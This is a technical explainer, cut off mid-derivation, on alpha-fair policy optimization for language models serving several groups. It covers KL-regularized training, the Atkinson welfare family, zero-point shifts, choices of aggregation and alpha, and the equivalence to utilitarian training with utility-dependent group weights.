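# Alpha-fair policy optimization as utilitarian optimization with utility-dependent group weights

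## Group rewards, KL-regularized training and the alpha-fair objective

Alpha-fair policy optimization trains one model to serve several groups of people who want different things from it. It raises a welfare function of the groups' separate average rewards, whereas ordinary training raises an average reward. The parameter alpha (α) sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to a group that is doing badly. At α = 0, the welfare function is a weighted sum, which is the utilitarian objective. As α grows, the function approaches the reward of the worst-off group. The method combines a standard way of fine-tuning language models with a family of formulas from the economics of inequality. Its gradient is that of a weighted sum of group rewards, with weights that change as the model changes.

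### One reward

A policy π is the probability distribution over responses y that a model gives for each prompt x. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard recipe, starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a language model that has already trained on good human-written answers, and shifts it towards responses with higher reward. The reward comes from a reward model, a function r(x, y) that developers fit to comparisons in which people said which of two responses they preferred. The usual link between comparisons and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₀ at

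$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the first response. The formula depends only on these gaps, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability. The comparisons therefore don't determine where zero lies, which matters for an alpha-fair objective but not when there is only one reward.

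Training also has to keep the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}.$$

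The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability on responses that are rare under π_ref. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

For one fixed reward and β above zero, this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes two lines. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and put that back into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π at all, and the second is at best zero, which happens only when π = π*.

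So training multiplies the odds between any two responses by the exponential of their reward gap over β, and a response that the reference policy never gives stays at probability zero. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal chances and the better one leads by 0.15. At β = 1 the better response ends up with a probability of 0.537, at β = 0.1 with 0.818, and at β = 0.01 with practically everything. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) gives the general statement: raising β never takes the optimal policy further from the reference policy in KL divergence, and the probability of any event moves by at most the square root of half that divergence. (In the middle case the divergence is 0.218, so the bound is 0.330, against an actual move of 0.318. Not much slack.)

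All of this takes r as given before training starts.

### Several rewards

People often disagree about which response is better, and a single reward model cannot represent that disagreement well. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, in which half the population assigns three responses the rewards 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled comparisons, every pair is an even split, so the data don't identify the middle response as a compromise. If developers record who made each comparison and fit two reward models, they can identify the compromise, but not by averaging the rewards, since all three responses average 1/2. The geometric mean distinguishes them because it is 1/2 for the compromise and 0 for the others. Zhong and colleagues restrict this part of their analysis to policies that give one fixed response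 to each prompt. The restriction matters because a policy that chooses between the two extremes with equal probability also gives each half of the population an expected reward of 1/2.

Each group g therefore has its own reward function r_g, and its group utility is the expected reward under the current policy:

$$U_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r_g(x,y)].$$

This is one number per group, averaged over prompts and the policy's randomness and measured from a chosen zero point. Each group also has a population weight ω_g, a fixed positive number such as its share of the population, and the weights sum to one. The weights are chosen separately from α. Zhong and colleagues make them equal and call that a normative choice. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) allow members of one designated subgroup to have a fixed multiple of everyone else's weight, depending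 on the application.

Take two groups, A and B, with population weights of 1/2 each, and a single prompt with two possible responses.

| | Reward to A | Reward to B |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Response 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A policy here is just a number p, the probability of response 1, and the group utilities are

$$U_A=0.3+0.6p,\qquad U_B=0.5-0.3p.$$

Without the KL penalty, the utilitarian objective is the weighted sum of the utilities, 0.4 + 0.15p. This increases with p, so the optimum is p = 1, which gives group A a utility of 0.9 and group B a utility of 0.2, the lowest that any policy could give B.

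The max-min objective, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off group, has a different answer. U_A rises with p and U_B falls, so the smaller of the two is highest where they are equal. Solving 0.3 + 0.6p = 0.5 − 0.3p gives p = 2/9, or about 0.222, and both groups then have 0.433. Compared with p = 1, A loses 0.467, B gains 0.233, and the average drops from 0.55 to 0.433. Whether that trade is worth making is a value judgement. The max-min policy has to randomize, because always giving response 2 leaves A at 0.3 and always giving response 1 leaves B at 0.2.

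### The alpha-fair family

The alpha-fair family connects these two answers. In its additive form, for positive utilities, the welfare function is

$$W_\alpha(\pi)=\sum_g \omega_g\,\frac{U_g(\pi)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}\quad(\alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\neq 1),\qquad W_1(\pi)=\sum_g\omega_g\log U_g(\pi).$$

For any α above zero, each group's term grows more slowly as its utility rises, so the same gain adds more to the objective when the group's utility is low. At α = 2 the term is −1/U, apart from the population weight. Raising a group's utility from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 1.67 to that term, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.14. The values are negative whenever α is above 1, which is harmless because higher values are still better.

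The logarithm at α = 1 comes from a limit of the additive form. Subtracting the constant 1/(1−α) from each term shifts every policy's score equally and leaves (U^{1−α} − 1)/(1−α), which approaches log U as α approaches 1.

The power-mean form is

$$M_\alpha(\pi)=\Big(\sum_g\omega_g\,U_g(\pi)^{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

and at α = 1 it is the weighted geometric mean, the exponential of W₁. It ranks policies exactly as the additive form does. To see this, write S for the sum inside the brackets, so that W = S/(1−α) and M = S^{1/(1−α)}. For α below 1, both increase with S. For α above 1, both decrease with S. Either way W and M go up and down together.

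The two forms differ in their units. If every group has utility c, the power mean is also c, because the weights sum to one. In *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) require their fairness measures to have this property so that welfare stays on the scale of an individual's reward when they trade it off against another term.

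Three values of α have names of their own:

- **α = 0.** Both forms reduce to the weighted sum of utilities, the utilitarian objective.
- **α = 1.** This is the Nash objective, after the mathematician John Nash, whose solution to the bargaining problem maximizes a product of gains. With equal population weights it comes to maximizing the product of the utilities.
- **α → ∞.** The power mean tends to the smallest utility, which gives the max-min objective. Take U_min outside the brackets and every remaining ratio U_g/U_min is at least 1, with a power that is becoming very negative. The terms for better-off groups vanish. What is left of the sum lies between the worst-off group's population weight and 1, and the outer exponent, which shrinks towards zero, takes anything in that range to 1.

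The last argument also shows that M is at most ω^{−1/(α−1)} times the minimum, where ω is the population weight of the worst-off group. With ω = 1/2 and α = 11, M is at most about 7% above the minimum. This factor tends to 1 as α → ∞, so population weights have no effect in the limit, and the worst-off group determines M whether it is 1% or 99% of the population.

The power means for three policies in the two-group example show the order changing.

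| Policy | U_A | U_B | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.424 | 0.327 | 0.200 |
| p = 0.222 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| p = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.387 | 0.375 | 0.300 |

The utilitarian policy scores well above the equal split at α = 0 and slightly below it at α = 1. The additive form gives the same ranking. At α = 2, for instance, its value is −3.06 for p = 1 and −2.31 for the equal split.

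For training, the welfare function takes the place of the expected reward, and the KL penalty stays:

$$\max_\pi\; W_\alpha(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}),$$

or the same with M in place of W. The choice of form now makes a difference. The two forms still rank policies alike on welfare, but at α = 2 the gap between those two policies is 0.75 in the additive form and 0.11 in the power mean, so the same β is a much weaker brake on the first. Nor does the exponential formula carry over directly, because for α above zero the welfare function is a curved function of several expectations, not the expectation of any one fixed reward.

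### Origins and use in training

The economist Anthony Atkinson introduced the family to the measurement of inequality in 1970, borrowing from work on risk aversion. *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion* (Creedy, 2019) explains that Atkinson asked what income, if everyone had it, would yield the same social welfare as the actual distribution. This "equally distributed equivalent" is the power mean. In the example above, at α = 1, utilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give the same social welfare as 0.424 for each group. Atkinson's index of inequality is the proportion by which the equivalent falls short of the average, here 1 − 0.424/0.55, or 0.23. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but Atkinson learned of them only after the journal had accepted his 1970 paper, according to a tribute by Aaberge et al. (2017).

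Network engineers came to the additive form through the problem of dividing bandwidth. In *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, Mo and Walrand (2000) wanted a rule that could be adjusted between efficiency and strict protection of the slowest connection. In one of their examples, one connection crosses two links in a row, and two other connections each use a different one of those links. If each link has capacity 1, maximizing the total gives the long connection nothing and the others 1 each. Max-min gives all three 1/2. At α = 1, the long connection gets 1/3 and the others get 2/3 each. Mo and Walrand proved that the solution approaches the max-min allocation as α goes to infinity. Their objective already included a fixed positive weight for each user.

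Machine learning researchers have since applied these welfare functions to quantities other than income and bandwidth. *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (Ban and Ji, 2024) allocates the speed at which each task's loss falls during a training step. *FairDICE* (2025) applies the additive form to the returns on several objectives when a policy learns from recorded data. An early application to language models, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), used a reward model to predict how much each member of a group would agree with a draft consensus statement and combined the predictions with a welfare function from this family, though its main results use α = 0. Ding and colleagues apply the welfare function earlier, during data collection. Their utilities measure how accurately the training labels reflect each person's preferences,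 and they use the welfare function to choose how to allocate a limited number of human labels among people. With a setting equivalent to α = 6 and double weight on a target group, collecting human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in preference prediction between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone.

Notation for the exponent varies across this literature. Zhong and colleagues call it α, Ding and colleagues call it ρ, and Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, call it p. All three exponents equal 1 − α, where α is the alpha-fair parameter, so an exponent of 1 gives the utilitarian objective and minus infinity gives max-min.

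The formulas also need positive utilities, which a fitted reward model does not guarantee. Ding and colleagues add a fixed positive shift to each utility, and so does *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), which applies the family to teams of cooperating agents. Zhong and colleagues build a constant into the reward and remark that a different constant may change the optimal policy.

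## Choosing the zero point, the level of aggregation and alpha

The constant that Zhong and colleagues build into their rewards affects how strongly the objective favours the worse-off group, but comparison data contain no information about it. Before training, a developer has to choose this constant, the value of α, and whether to apply the welfare function to single responses or to averages.

### The zero point

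The formulas fail when utilities are negative, as *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) points out for a power mean of several agents' rewards. At α = 2, each term is −1/U, so a group at 0.1 contributes −10 and a group at −0.1 contributes +10. An optimizer would therefore do best by pushing a group's utility just below zero. With most fractional exponents, the term for a negative utility isn't a real number.

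The simplest remedy is the positive shift, here called ν. Zhong and colleagues use rewards that are linear in a set of features, with a known bound on the absolute value of the linear part. They conservatively set ν above that bound, so every possible policy gives every group a positive utility.

The shift has a cost. In the additive form, a small gain to group g now counts at ω_g(U_g + ν)^−α per unit, where without the shift it would count at ω_g U_g^−α. One way to measure inequality aversion is to ask by what percentage this weight falls when the group's utility rises by 1%. Without a shift the answer is α, whatever the utility. With a shift it is

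$$-\frac{d\log\,(U+\nu)^{-\alpha}}{d\log U}=\frac{\alpha U}{U+\nu}.$$

For α = 6 and ν = 0.5, this effective exponent is about 3.7 for a group with U = 0.8 but only 1 for a group with U = 0.1. The shift therefore weakens inequality aversion most among the groups with the lowest utility.

In the two-group example, raising the probability p of response 1 helps A at a rate of 0.6 and hurts B at a rate of 0.3. Without a KL penalty, the best p is the one at which B's gains count twice as much as A's, so that (U_A + ν)/(U_B + ν) = 2^(1/α), or p = 1 if no policy reaches that point. At α = 2, changing only the shift ν moves the best p a long way.

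| Shift ν | Best p at α = 2 | U_A | U_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.397 | 0.539 | 0.381 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.660 | 0.320 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.781 | 0.259 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 |

The table gives utilities before the shift. With ν = 1.5, the utilitarian policy maximizes the objective even though α is still 2, so specifying the objective requires both α and the zero point.

Adding a shift ν also makes the ranking of policies depend on the units of reward. Without a shift, multiplying every reward by ten changes the balance against the KL penalty but not the ranking on welfare. With α = 2 and ν = 0.5, the utilitarian policy's utilities of 0.9 and 0.2 tie with an equal split at 0.433. The equal split ranks higher if all rewards are multiplied by ten, and lower if they are divided by ten. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) treats this pattern as a possible ethical principle: a preference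 for an unequal outcome over an equal one must persist when both shrink in proportion, but may reverse when they grow. A developer might want this property, but adding ν only to keep the powers defined introduces it too.

Each group's comparisons determine its rewards only up to an additive constant, so the zero points of two groups' reward models may not match, and shifting all rewards by the same amount does not correct this. The mismatch does not affect the utilitarian optimum, but it can change even the max-min policy. For example, adding 0.2 to all of B's rewards moves the max-min policy from p = 0.222 to p = 0.444. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) sets the constants by requiring every reward function to have the same expected value C under a known baseline policy.

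Suppose the baseline gives the two responses equal chances, so that A has 0.6 and B has 0.35. Setting C = 0.5 takes 0.1 off A's rewards and adds 0.15 to B's. The max-min policy is then the baseline itself, because any move away from it helps one group at the other's expense, and the best policy at α = 2 goes from p = 0.397 to p = 0.702. Being worst off now means having gained least since the baseline. That is a sensible reading if the baseline was a fair place to start, and if it wasn't, the normalization erases B's original disadvantage. C also acts as a shift in its own right, so a large C weakens inequality aversion just as a large ν does. Nor does it guarantee positive utilities for policies much worse than the baseline, and Xiong and Singh separately assume that rewards are never negative. (The softmin objective accepts negative rewards and ignores a common shift, though not a different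 shift for each group.)

### Responses, prompts or the whole distribution

The welfare function F, in either form, has so far applied to each group's expected reward over all prompts and responses. It could come in earlier. With r(x, y) now standing for the list of all the groups' rewards, the candidates are

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[F(r(x,y))\big],\qquad \mathbb{E}_x\big[F(\mathbb{E}_{y}[r(x,y)])\big],\qquad F\big(\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[r(x,y)]\big).$$

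All levels of aggregation are equivalent at α = 0, since an average of sums is a sum of averages, but they can rank policies differently at any α above zero. For example, suppose some responses give groups A and B utilities of (1, 0), others give (0, 1), and a compromise response gives each group 0.4. The table shows the power mean at α = 1 with equal population weights.

| Policy | Applied to each response | Applied to each prompt's averages | Applied to overall averages |
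|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1) on every prompt | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always (1, 0) on half the prompts, always (0, 1) on the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always the compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The compromise is the best policy in the first column and the worst in the last.

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) makes the response-level choice for a language model by training with the reward √(UL). U and L score a single response for the user and for the model, mainly on answer quality and length. The reward is zero if either score is zero, so a response cannot earn reward by serving only one side. Because √(UL) is a fixed number for each response, it is mathematically an ordinary reward, and the exponential formula for the KL-regularized optimum applies directly. The weight on each side's score depends on the response, not on how often the policy gives it.

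When F is applied to expectations instead, a group's weight depends on its average reward, which changes with the policy. Each group has a separate weight for each prompt if the averages are per prompt, and one weight across all prompts if they are overall. Applying F to each response's rewards looks similar on paper to applying it to expected rewards, and Xiong and Singh's article does both. It introduces a power mean of the rewards for each response and later works with expected rewards.

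Applying F to each response requires every response to have a positive reward for every group, where before only the averages had to be positive. It also means that the additive and power-mean forms no longer always rank policies the same way. Compare a sure response worth 0.6 to both groups with a policy that gives both groups 1 nine times in ten and 0.1 otherwise. At α = 2, the expected power mean is higher for the gamble (0.91 versus 0.6), but the expected additive form is higher for the sure response (−1.67 versus −1.9) because it penalizes risk as well as inequality.

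Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* for fairness in every episode (one complete run of a task). They prefer a sure alternative that gives each user slightly less than 0.5 to the coin flip, which is fair only on average and leaves one user with nothing every time. Expected welfare, which scores each episode before averaging, is also the stricter measure. Because these welfare functions are concave, it is never higher than the welfare of the expected rewards (Jensen's inequality).

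*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite position. It argues that optimizing expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness, because the welfare function is nonlinear, and that the function must be applied to expected returns. Jensen's inequality undermines this argument, and the paper's own method doesn't follow it. The method tracks the rewards that each party has accumulated and rewards the agent for each step's increase in welfare. The expected sum of these increases is the expected welfare of the final totals, which the paper had rejected as an objective.

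A better argument for using expectations comes from the case where the compromise is not available and the only responses are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both score zero at the response level, so a policy that chooses between them by a fair coin flip gets the same score as one that always sides with A. Applied to expectations, the objective scores the coin flip higher, which fits the familiar practice of taking turns when no single outcome is fair.

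Optimizing overall averages can also leave both groups better off than optimizing each prompt separately, because each group can get its preferred response on the prompts it cares about most. Suppose there are two equally common prompts. On one, the model can choose a response that gives the two groups utilities of (1, 0.2) or one that gives them (0.5, 0.5). On the other, the choice is between (0.2, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). At α = 1, optimizing each prompt separately gives the lopsided response a third of the time, and each group's average utility is 0.533. Optimizing the overall averages always gives the lopsided response, and each group averages 0.6.

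The right level of aggregation depends largely on who bears the outcomes. If the same people use a model hundreds of times, each of them receives close to the average, but if a single response settles something for both groups, neither group benefits from the other responses the policy might have produced.

Computational difficulty does not settle whether to optimize expected welfare or the welfare of expected rewards in language models. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare, even in a small environment with no randomness. Their proof recasts the division of indivisible items among users as a task in which each step gives one item to one user. The Nash welfare of expected rewards can be optimized efficiently, but the difficulty with expected welfare comes from rewards that accumulate over many steps.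 When an episode is a single response, expected welfare is the easier objective because the welfare of each response is just a scalar reward.

### Choosing alpha

α determines how much more a gain to a worse-off group counts than the same gain to a better-off one. If A has k times B's utility and their population weights are equal, a small gain to B counts k^α times as much as the same gain to A. In the example, the utilitarian policy gives A 4.5 times B's utility. For each α, the table shows the relative weight of a gain to B at that policy and the optimal policy for that α, with no shift and no KL penalty.

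| α | Worth of a gain to B, relative to A, at (0.9, 0.2) | Best p | U_A | U_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.944 | 0.867 | 0.217 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.583 | 0.650 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 20.3 | 0.397 | 0.539 | 0.381 |
| 6 | 8,304 | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.416 |

Above α = 1, the additive form also limits how much one group can lose to benefit another. Suppose both groups start at 0.5 and α = 2, so that their terms add up to −4. However much A gains, its term can only rise to zero, so welfare must fall if B drops below 0.25, half of its starting utility. At α = 6 the floor is about 87% of the starting utility, and at α = 1 or below there is no floor. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) proposes using a protected level of this kind to elicit α. The more common method is a "leaky bucket" question, which asks how much of a transfer from rich to poor may be lost on the way. The article conjectures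 that questions about protection lead to higher values of α, partly because people give losses more weight than gains.

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 UK adults how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from various starting points on a scale of 0 to 10. If the importance of going from 2 to 3 is set at 100, the median answer for going from 9 to 10 was 49, and the fitted α was 0.48. That may be too low, because the fitted α was −0.10 among the 21% of respondents who said the question made no sense to them and 0.61 among those to whom it made complete sense.

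Layard and Oparina report that estimates of α for income are usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when people are asked about transfers, but range from 1 to over 3 when people choose between whole societies. They also describe a study in which 300 UK adults chose between gambles over life satisfaction. Their answers implied that a move from 8 to 10 was worth between 2% and 13% of a move from 2 to 4, which corresponds to an α between about 1.8 and 3.3. In the two-group example, raising α from 0.1 to 3 moves the best policy from p = 1 to p = 0.34, most of the way to max-min.

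None of these numbers carries over directly to a reward model, because an estimate of α depends on the scale people used to answer. If Layard and Oparina's scale had run from 1 to 11, with the same labels and the same answers, the fitted α would have been almost a fifth higher.

It is safer to ask about utilities that the model will actually produce. For example, a respondent choosing between (0.9, 0.2) and 0.433 for each group will prefer the equal split if their α is above about 0.93. If they do, offering 0.37 each instead tests whether their α is above about 1.5, and so on. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a search that adapts each question to the answers so far. With a very tight error tolerance, the search needed ten questions or fewer on average and never more than 25.

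Unlike α, however, their exponent applies to losses. It starts at 1 for the utilitarian case and rises to infinity, where only the largest loss counts. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that power means of losses and of utilities are not equivalent. For example, with an exponent of 2 and losses measured as 1 − U, a gain to B at 0.2 counts 8 times as much as a gain to A at 0.9. If B were at zero, it would count 10 times as much, whereas the weight U^−α would be infinite. The search method should also work for α, but the exponents it found cannot be used as values of α.

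Becquey and colleagues tested their search on four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, rather than on people. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four gave roughly utilitarian answers when the search began at the utilitarian end, and tended to give more egalitarian ones when it began at the other end. The researchers suspect that the models' answers follow whatever position the questions seem to imply. A model's answers are therefore a poor substitute for those of the people affected.

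Past decisions can replace interviews as the data for estimating the exponent. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows how to fit it to pairwise choices between lists of utilities. The number of choices needed grows with the logarithm of the number of parties if the population weights are known, and slightly faster than the number of parties itself if they are unknown. Real answers are also noisy. If a fraction q of them are wrong at random, the number of choices needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)², which is about 2.8 at q = 0.2.

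Another option is to skip elicitation. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) recommends varying α, looking at the solutions and picking one. The decision-maker then sees utilities such as 0.65 and 0.325 instead of an abstract exponent, and the solutions already reflect whatever shift is in use. This requires one optimization per value of α.

If nobody has recorded which group each annotator belongs to, any α above zero also requires richer preference data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews results showing that one comparison per annotator is not enough to determine which of two responses is better under a more egalitarian objective. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population, and so to optimize any welfare function.

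### A worked case: Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition

The label-buying method of Ding and colleagues, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (October 2026), puts numbers on all of these choices. The utility U_i of simulated person i is 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels in the training data. Buying a human label for comparison j removes that comparison's error, which the method estimates as s_ij. With M comparisons per person, and in the notation used here, the welfare gain from one label is approximately

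$$\Delta_{ij}\approx\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\times\omega_i\times(U_i+\nu)^{\rho-1}.$$

The main inequality-averse setting uses ρ = −5, equivalent to α = 6, and a shift ν of 0.5. The method collects the human label with the largest estimated gain, updates that person's utility and repeats until 20% of the comparisons have human labels. Ding and colleagues prove that this greedy procedure exactly maximizes the estimated welfare.

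With utilities around 0.8, the effective exponent is the 3.7 calculated above. Before any purchases, the average utility in the Africa dataset was 0.819, and the worst-represented tenth of people averaged 0.771. A gain at the lower level counts 1.25 times as much as a gain at the higher one, compared with 1.44 times without the shift. Both ratios are small compared with the fixed double weight that members of the target group receive, and changing α had much less effect than changing the group weight. With equal population weights, going from α = 0 to α = 6 raised label quality for the worst-represented tenth by 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. At α = 0, doubling the target group's weight raised its label quality by 9 to 10 points.

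Ding and colleagues use the welfare function only to choose which labels to buy. They then train the policy with direct preference optimization, which fits a model to comparisons without a separate reward model, and they weight every comparison equally. The 75–86% of the prediction gap that they recover is therefore evidence about allocating labels, not about training a policy on an alpha-fair objective. The result also depends little on α. Choosing labels by the base model's uncertainty, with the same welfare weights, recovered only 40–49%. When Ding and colleagues varied the welfare settings on two datasets, every measure of the trained policy's accuracy for people in the training data changed by at most 0.13 points, whereas the advantage over choosing labels at random was at least 0.37 points.

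## Deriving the group weights and what the equivalence proves

When Ding and colleagues estimate the value of a label, they multiply the improvement by a population weight and a negative power of the person's utility. The same factor appears in the gradient of every alpha-fair objective, so a developer can train on one with software built for an ordinary weighted reward. For a single small training step, alpha-fair training is exactly utilitarian training with particular weights. The equivalence holds for the finished policy only under certain conditions, and even then the weights may not determine the policy.

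### The gradient

Let θ stand for the model's parameters. Changing θ affects welfare only through the group utilities, so the chain rule gives, for the additive form,

$$\nabla_\theta W_\alpha=\sum_g w_g\,\nabla_\theta U_g,\qquad w_g=\omega_g\,U_g^{-\alpha}.$$

The derivative of U^(1−α)/(1−α) is U^−α, and the derivative of log U is 1/U, so the formula also covers α = 1. The gradient ∇U_g points in the direction that raises group g's expected reward fastest, and the welfare weight w_g multiplies it.

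For the power mean, write S again for the sum of ω_g U_g^(1−α), so that M = S^(1/(1−α)). Then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial U_g}=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,S^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}\,(1-\alpha)\,\omega_g U_g^{-\alpha}=\omega_g\Big(\frac{U_g}{M}\Big)^{-\alpha},$$

because S^(α/(1−α)) is M^α. At the utilitarian policy of the two-group example, with utilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the additive weights at α = 2 are 0.617 and 12.5, and the power-mean weights are 0.066 and 1.339. The ratio is 20.25 in both cases. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the power-mean weights alone and divide the additive ones by 100.

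In both forms the gradient of welfare has the same structure as the gradient of a single expected reward:

$$\nabla_\theta W_\alpha=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(\sum_g w_g\,r_g(x,y)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big].$$

The inner bracket is the weighted reward. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, derive this expression for tasks with many steps, with the alpha-fair sum as their main example. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the corresponding product for a team of agents. In practice, a developer estimates each group's utility, computes the weights from those estimates, and passes the weighted reward to an ordinary training algorithm. Estimating the utilities introduces sampling error into the weights.

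The algorithm must treat the weights as constants when it differentiates, which gives the exact welfare gradient. If it also differentiated the additive weights, it would follow the gradient of the sum of w_g U_g. That sum equals (1−α)W, so its gradient is zero at α = 1 and points opposite to the gradient of W for any larger α. With the power-mean weights, the sum of w_g U_g is M itself, so the gradient is correct whether or not the algorithm differentiates the weights. *APPA* (2026), a method for fine-tuning a language model on several groups' preferences, computes group weights from past rewards and holds them fixed within each iteration. A group's weight falls as its rewards improve, although the weights don't come from one fixed α.

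Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, so without a KL penalty only their ratios matter:

$$\frac{w_B}{w_A}=\frac{\omega_B}{\omega_A}\Big(\frac{U_A}{U_B}\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

A group with half the utility of another therefore gets 2^α times the weight per head. Its total weight also depends on its size. If the worse-off group is 10% of the population and has half the utility of everyone else, its total weight at α = 2 is 0.4, compared with 0.9 for the majority, and it exceeds the majority's weight only when α is above about 3.2.

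In the two-group example, raising p helps A twice as much as it hurts B, so the gradient points towards response 1 as long as B's weight is less than twice A's. At p = 0.5, A's utility is 0.6 and B's is 0.35, so B's weight is 1.71 times A's at α = 1 and 2.94 times A's at α = 2. Training from this policy therefore moves towards response 1 at α = 1 and towards response 2 at α = 2.

### The equivalence and its proof

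Suppose a policy π* maximizes a differentiable welfare function F. Let U* be its utilities and w* the welfare weights at that point. If the attainable utilities form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members, then

$$\sum_g w^*_g\,U_g\;\le\;\sum_g w^*_g\,U^*_g\qquad\text{for every attainable } U.$$

In words, the welfare-optimal policy also maximizes the weighted sum of utilities, with the weights frozen at the values it produces.

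To prove this, we move a fraction t of the way from U* towards any attainable U. Every point along the way is attainable by convexity, so welfare there is no higher than at U*. The rate of change of welfare at t = 0 is therefore zero or negative. By the chain rule, that rate is the sum of w*_g(U_g − U*_g) over the groups g, which gives the inequality.

This half of the argument never uses the concavity of F. Concavity is what makes the reverse direction work. A concave function lies on or below its tangents, so

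$$F(U)\;\le\;F(U^*)+\sum_g w^*_g\,(U_g-U^*_g).$$

If π* maximizes the weighted sum under the weights it produces, the last term is never positive, so no policy has higher welfare than π*. Both alpha-fair forms are concave for positive utilities, so when the attainable set is convex, the alpha-fair optimal policies are exactly the fixed points, meaning the policies that are optimal under the weights they produce.

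The attainable set is convex if the developer can choose any distribution over responses, because averaging two policies' response probabilities for each prompt also averages their expected rewards. In the example, the set is the line segment from (0.3, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.2). In tasks with several steps, averaging the policies' action probabilities may not average their rewards, because earlier actions affect which situations come later. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) therefore averages occupancy measures, which record how often a policy is in each state and takes each action there, and constructs the policy that corresponds to the average.

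The result has a geometric interpretation. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes utilitarian alignment as maximizing a linear function over a convex set, with the optimum where a line of constant welfare touches the set. An alpha-fair objective has curves of constant welfare instead. At the point where the highest attainable curve touches the set, the curve's tangent is a line of constant weighted utility, and its slope gives the ratio of the weights.

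At α = 1, the inequality also implies that every group gets at least its population share of the highest utility any policy could give it, provided no attainable utility is negative. The weights are ω_g/U*_g, so the right-hand side is the sum of the population weights, which is 1. The terms on the left are nonnegative, so none can exceed 1, which gives the bound. In the example, the bounds are 0.45 for A and 0.25 for B, and the groups get 0.65 and 0.325. Mandal and Gan use the same kind of first-order condition to show that, with n equally weighted groups, the Nash policy gives each group at least 1/n of the utility it would have under the max-min policy.

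### The example, and why the weights do not determine the policy

With no shift and no KL penalty, the gradient is zero where B's weight is twice A's, which means that U_A/U_B = 2^(1/α). Writing k for this ratio and solving for p,

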